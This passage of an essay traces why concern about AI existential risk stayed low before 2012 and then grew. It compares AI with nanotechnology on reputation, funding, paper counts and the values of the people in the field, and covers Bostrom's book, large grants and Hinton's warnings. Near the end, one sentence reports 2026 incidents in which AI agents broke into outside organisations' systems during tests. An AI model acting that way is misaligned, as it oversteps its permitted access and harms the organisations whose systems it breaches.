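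In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky discussed AI's reputation for failing to deliver on its promises. Building a star out of hydrogen is also very hard, he wrote, but astronomers are not known for promising to build stars and failing. He concluded that people easily and greatly overestimate how well they understand intelligence. This conclusion applies equally to people who predict disaster.

In his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers said he thought an intelligence explosion ought to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but few of them had discussed it. Good was an eminent academic, yet his 1965 paper received little appreciation at the time. Later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. Chalmers suggested that the idea's speculative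 flavour had perhaps put academics off. He thought this a shame because the argument deserved serious attention.

Chalmers offered this explanation tentatively, but it is plausible. The neglect may also have sustained itself. When academics avoid a subject, outsiders write most of the literature on it, and their lack of credentials gives academics another reason to stay away. Yudkowsky had no academic post, and many of the people around him were transhumanists. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the subject reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion.

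AI risk was not completely neglected. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky pointed out that the leading AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, had a few pages on AI risk and friendly AI. Molecular nanotechnology also had a reputation problem. In 2003 the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in print that Drexler's assemblers could not work, and accused Drexler of frightening children. Reputation can therefore help explain why both dangers ranked below nuclear war, but not why one ranked below the other.

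### Money and agencies

Nanotechnology as a whole received far more money than AI safety. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates American federal research in the field, put the government's 2008 spending at about $1.5 billion, and classified a little under $70 million of it as research on environmental, health and safety effects. That safety research alone received more than a hundred times the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget.

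Almost none of this money went towards preventing the disasters that Bostrom, Treder and Phoenix had described. Toxicologists used it to study, for instance, whether tiny particles damage the lungs or build up in soil and water. Their results could help regulators limit how much dust factory workers breathe in, but wouldn't help prevent an arms race between countries with self-copying factories. The groups that did work on molecular manufacturing were, like the Singularity Institute, small non-profits. The budgets therefore don't show that governments thought nanotechnology was more likely than AI to end humanity.

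Concern about a danger can grow once institutions exist to deal with it, as the case of nanoparticles shows. Nanoparticles were already in products, so agencies had something to regulate and universities could apply for grants to study it. The grants paid for experts, who published papers and spoke to journalists. In 2008 it was much easier for a young scientist to make a career in nanoparticle safety than in AI safety. But governments had set up those programmes because some people were already concerned, so the institutions were also partly a result of concern.

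### Counting papers on extinction

Bostrom quantified his old remark about the dung fly. For a 2013 essay, he searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction, according to *Endgame Philosophy*.

*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) found that the ratio depends on the search terms. Its searches used a different database, Google Scholar, and covered papers published since 2018.

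| Search terms | Results |
|---|---:|
| Dung beetles | 1,830 |
| Human extinction | 449 |
| Human extinction, existential risk or global catastrophic risk | 940 |
| The same, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts harmful to people | 1,180 |

Excluding citation-only entries reduced the beetle results to 1,080 and left the last search with more. However, many papers in a sample from that last search had nothing to do with existential risk.

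Neither count measures how much work people do to prevent human extinction. A paper on arms control or influenza vaccines may never contain the phrase "human extinction", and governments probably spend far more on such dangers than on beetles. The counts also provide no information about AI in particular. But they do support the institutional explanation in one respect. A student who wanted to study dung beetles could go with a professor to a nearby park and set traps, but few universities taught courses on human extinction or had lists of open questions for newcomers.

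### The values of a small group

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge argued that their own field's priorities came from an unrepresentative set of beliefs, which they called the techno-utopian approach. This approach combined strong longtermism, which gives the far future overwhelming importance, with transhumanism and utilitarianism, which Beard and Torres also criticise. Cremer and Kemp cited a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent were male and the median age was in the early thirties. Most of the field's researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and technology billionaires provided much of their funding.

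Cremer and Kemp thought that these beliefs raised AI's ranking. If researchers look for a single hazard that could kill everyone, they have to imagine how it would do so. Scientists know enough about climate change to rule out many such scenarios, but they have little data for ruling out scenarios about superintelligence. Cremer and Kemp warned that a field that works this way "will end up writing science fiction". They pointed out that Ord had called AI the most speculative case among the major risks in his book, although he also ranked it highest.

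Cremer and Kemp also noticed that the field was more willing to restrict dangerous biology than to stop AI research. They suspected this was because AI, unlike risky experiments on viruses, is central to the techno-utopian future. They cited a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research, as a counterexample to the field's frequent claim that nobody could stop a powerful technology.

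The criticism explains some features of the early rankings well, such as why the Oxford survey didn't ask about climate change. It explains AI's position less convincingly. The Oxford participants' median estimates placed AI third in expected deaths even when counting only people already alive. Yudkowsky now wants to shut AI development down, which is also evidence against the suspicion that techno-utopian values rule out stopping AI.

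A defender of the field could add that a rule against speculative dangers would exclude any new technology until it had caused harm. In *Democratising Risk*, a later version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) called for researchers to state their assumptions openly and to learn from risk assessment in fields such as climate science. That is a sensible response to speculation that doesn't require ignoring AI.

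Their criticism explains why a small group ranked AI high, but it could explain why everyone else ranked it low only if outsiders knew about the group's unusual values and discounted its warnings because of them.

### What happened after 2012

If weak evidence kept concern low, more capable systems should have raised it, especially among experts. If reputation was the obstacle, respected people could have raised concern without new evidence. If the problem was a lack of institutions, concern should have grown after funding and jobs became available. If AI's high rank reflected the values of a small group, concern should have grown with that group's influence and stayed mostly within its circle.

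The changes in evidence, reputation and institutions overlapped. In 2012 a neural network won a well-known image recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began to invest heavily in neural networks. Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned about AI the same year, and Musk soon gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on such risks.

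Bostrom's book is the best evidence that reputation and clear writing mattered. Its central argument was close to the one Yudkowsky had published six years earlier, but it came from an Oxford professor and filled a whole book. In their reply to Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell attributed the book's impact to its clear explanation, not to Bostrom's surveys. Critics also began to respond in public. Muehlhauser's *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015) dated the "modern" discussion from the book's release and listed his answers to critics, including Ng and Etzioni of the 2008–09 panel.

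Most of the funding for AI risk came after this. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 the funder Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI, compared with $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk, but they totaled about 360 times the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget. *Practically a Book Review* describes how AI risk went from the pet concern of "a few weird transhumanists" to a respectable, medium-sized field, with safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and researchers at several leading universities.

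Karnofsky had by then become a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp thought his later writing echoed the techno-utopian approach, so his example partly supports their account. But he did not simply adopt the founders' framework. In *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he said the right concern was global catastrophic risks, not existential risks alone.

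Concern among AI researchers who had never belonged to the early groups is better evidence that AI's capability mattered. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. That May, he and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention nanotechnology.

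Like superintelligent AI, molecular nanotechnology had a famous book, well-known advocates and an association with transhumanism, yet concern about it faded. This suggests that a book and prominent supporters are not enough to sustain concern about a technology that makes no visible progress. But one comparison can't prove this, since molecular nanotechnology never received endorsements or donations on the scale that AI safety did.

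Accidents can explain little of the rise. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests, came after the books, most of the endorsements and much of the funding. They may have raised concern further, but by then AI was also much more capable and constantly in the news, which could have had the same effect.

These causes also reinforced one another. Better AI systems made Bostrom's argument seem more urgent, his book made the subject easier for academics to discuss, and respected academics made it easier for donors to give. Donors then paid for research and surveys that brought the subject more attention. Karnofsky said in 2012 that clearer arguments from the institute and stronger endorsements could change his mind. By 2021 both had improved, and AI had advanced faster than many researchers had expected.
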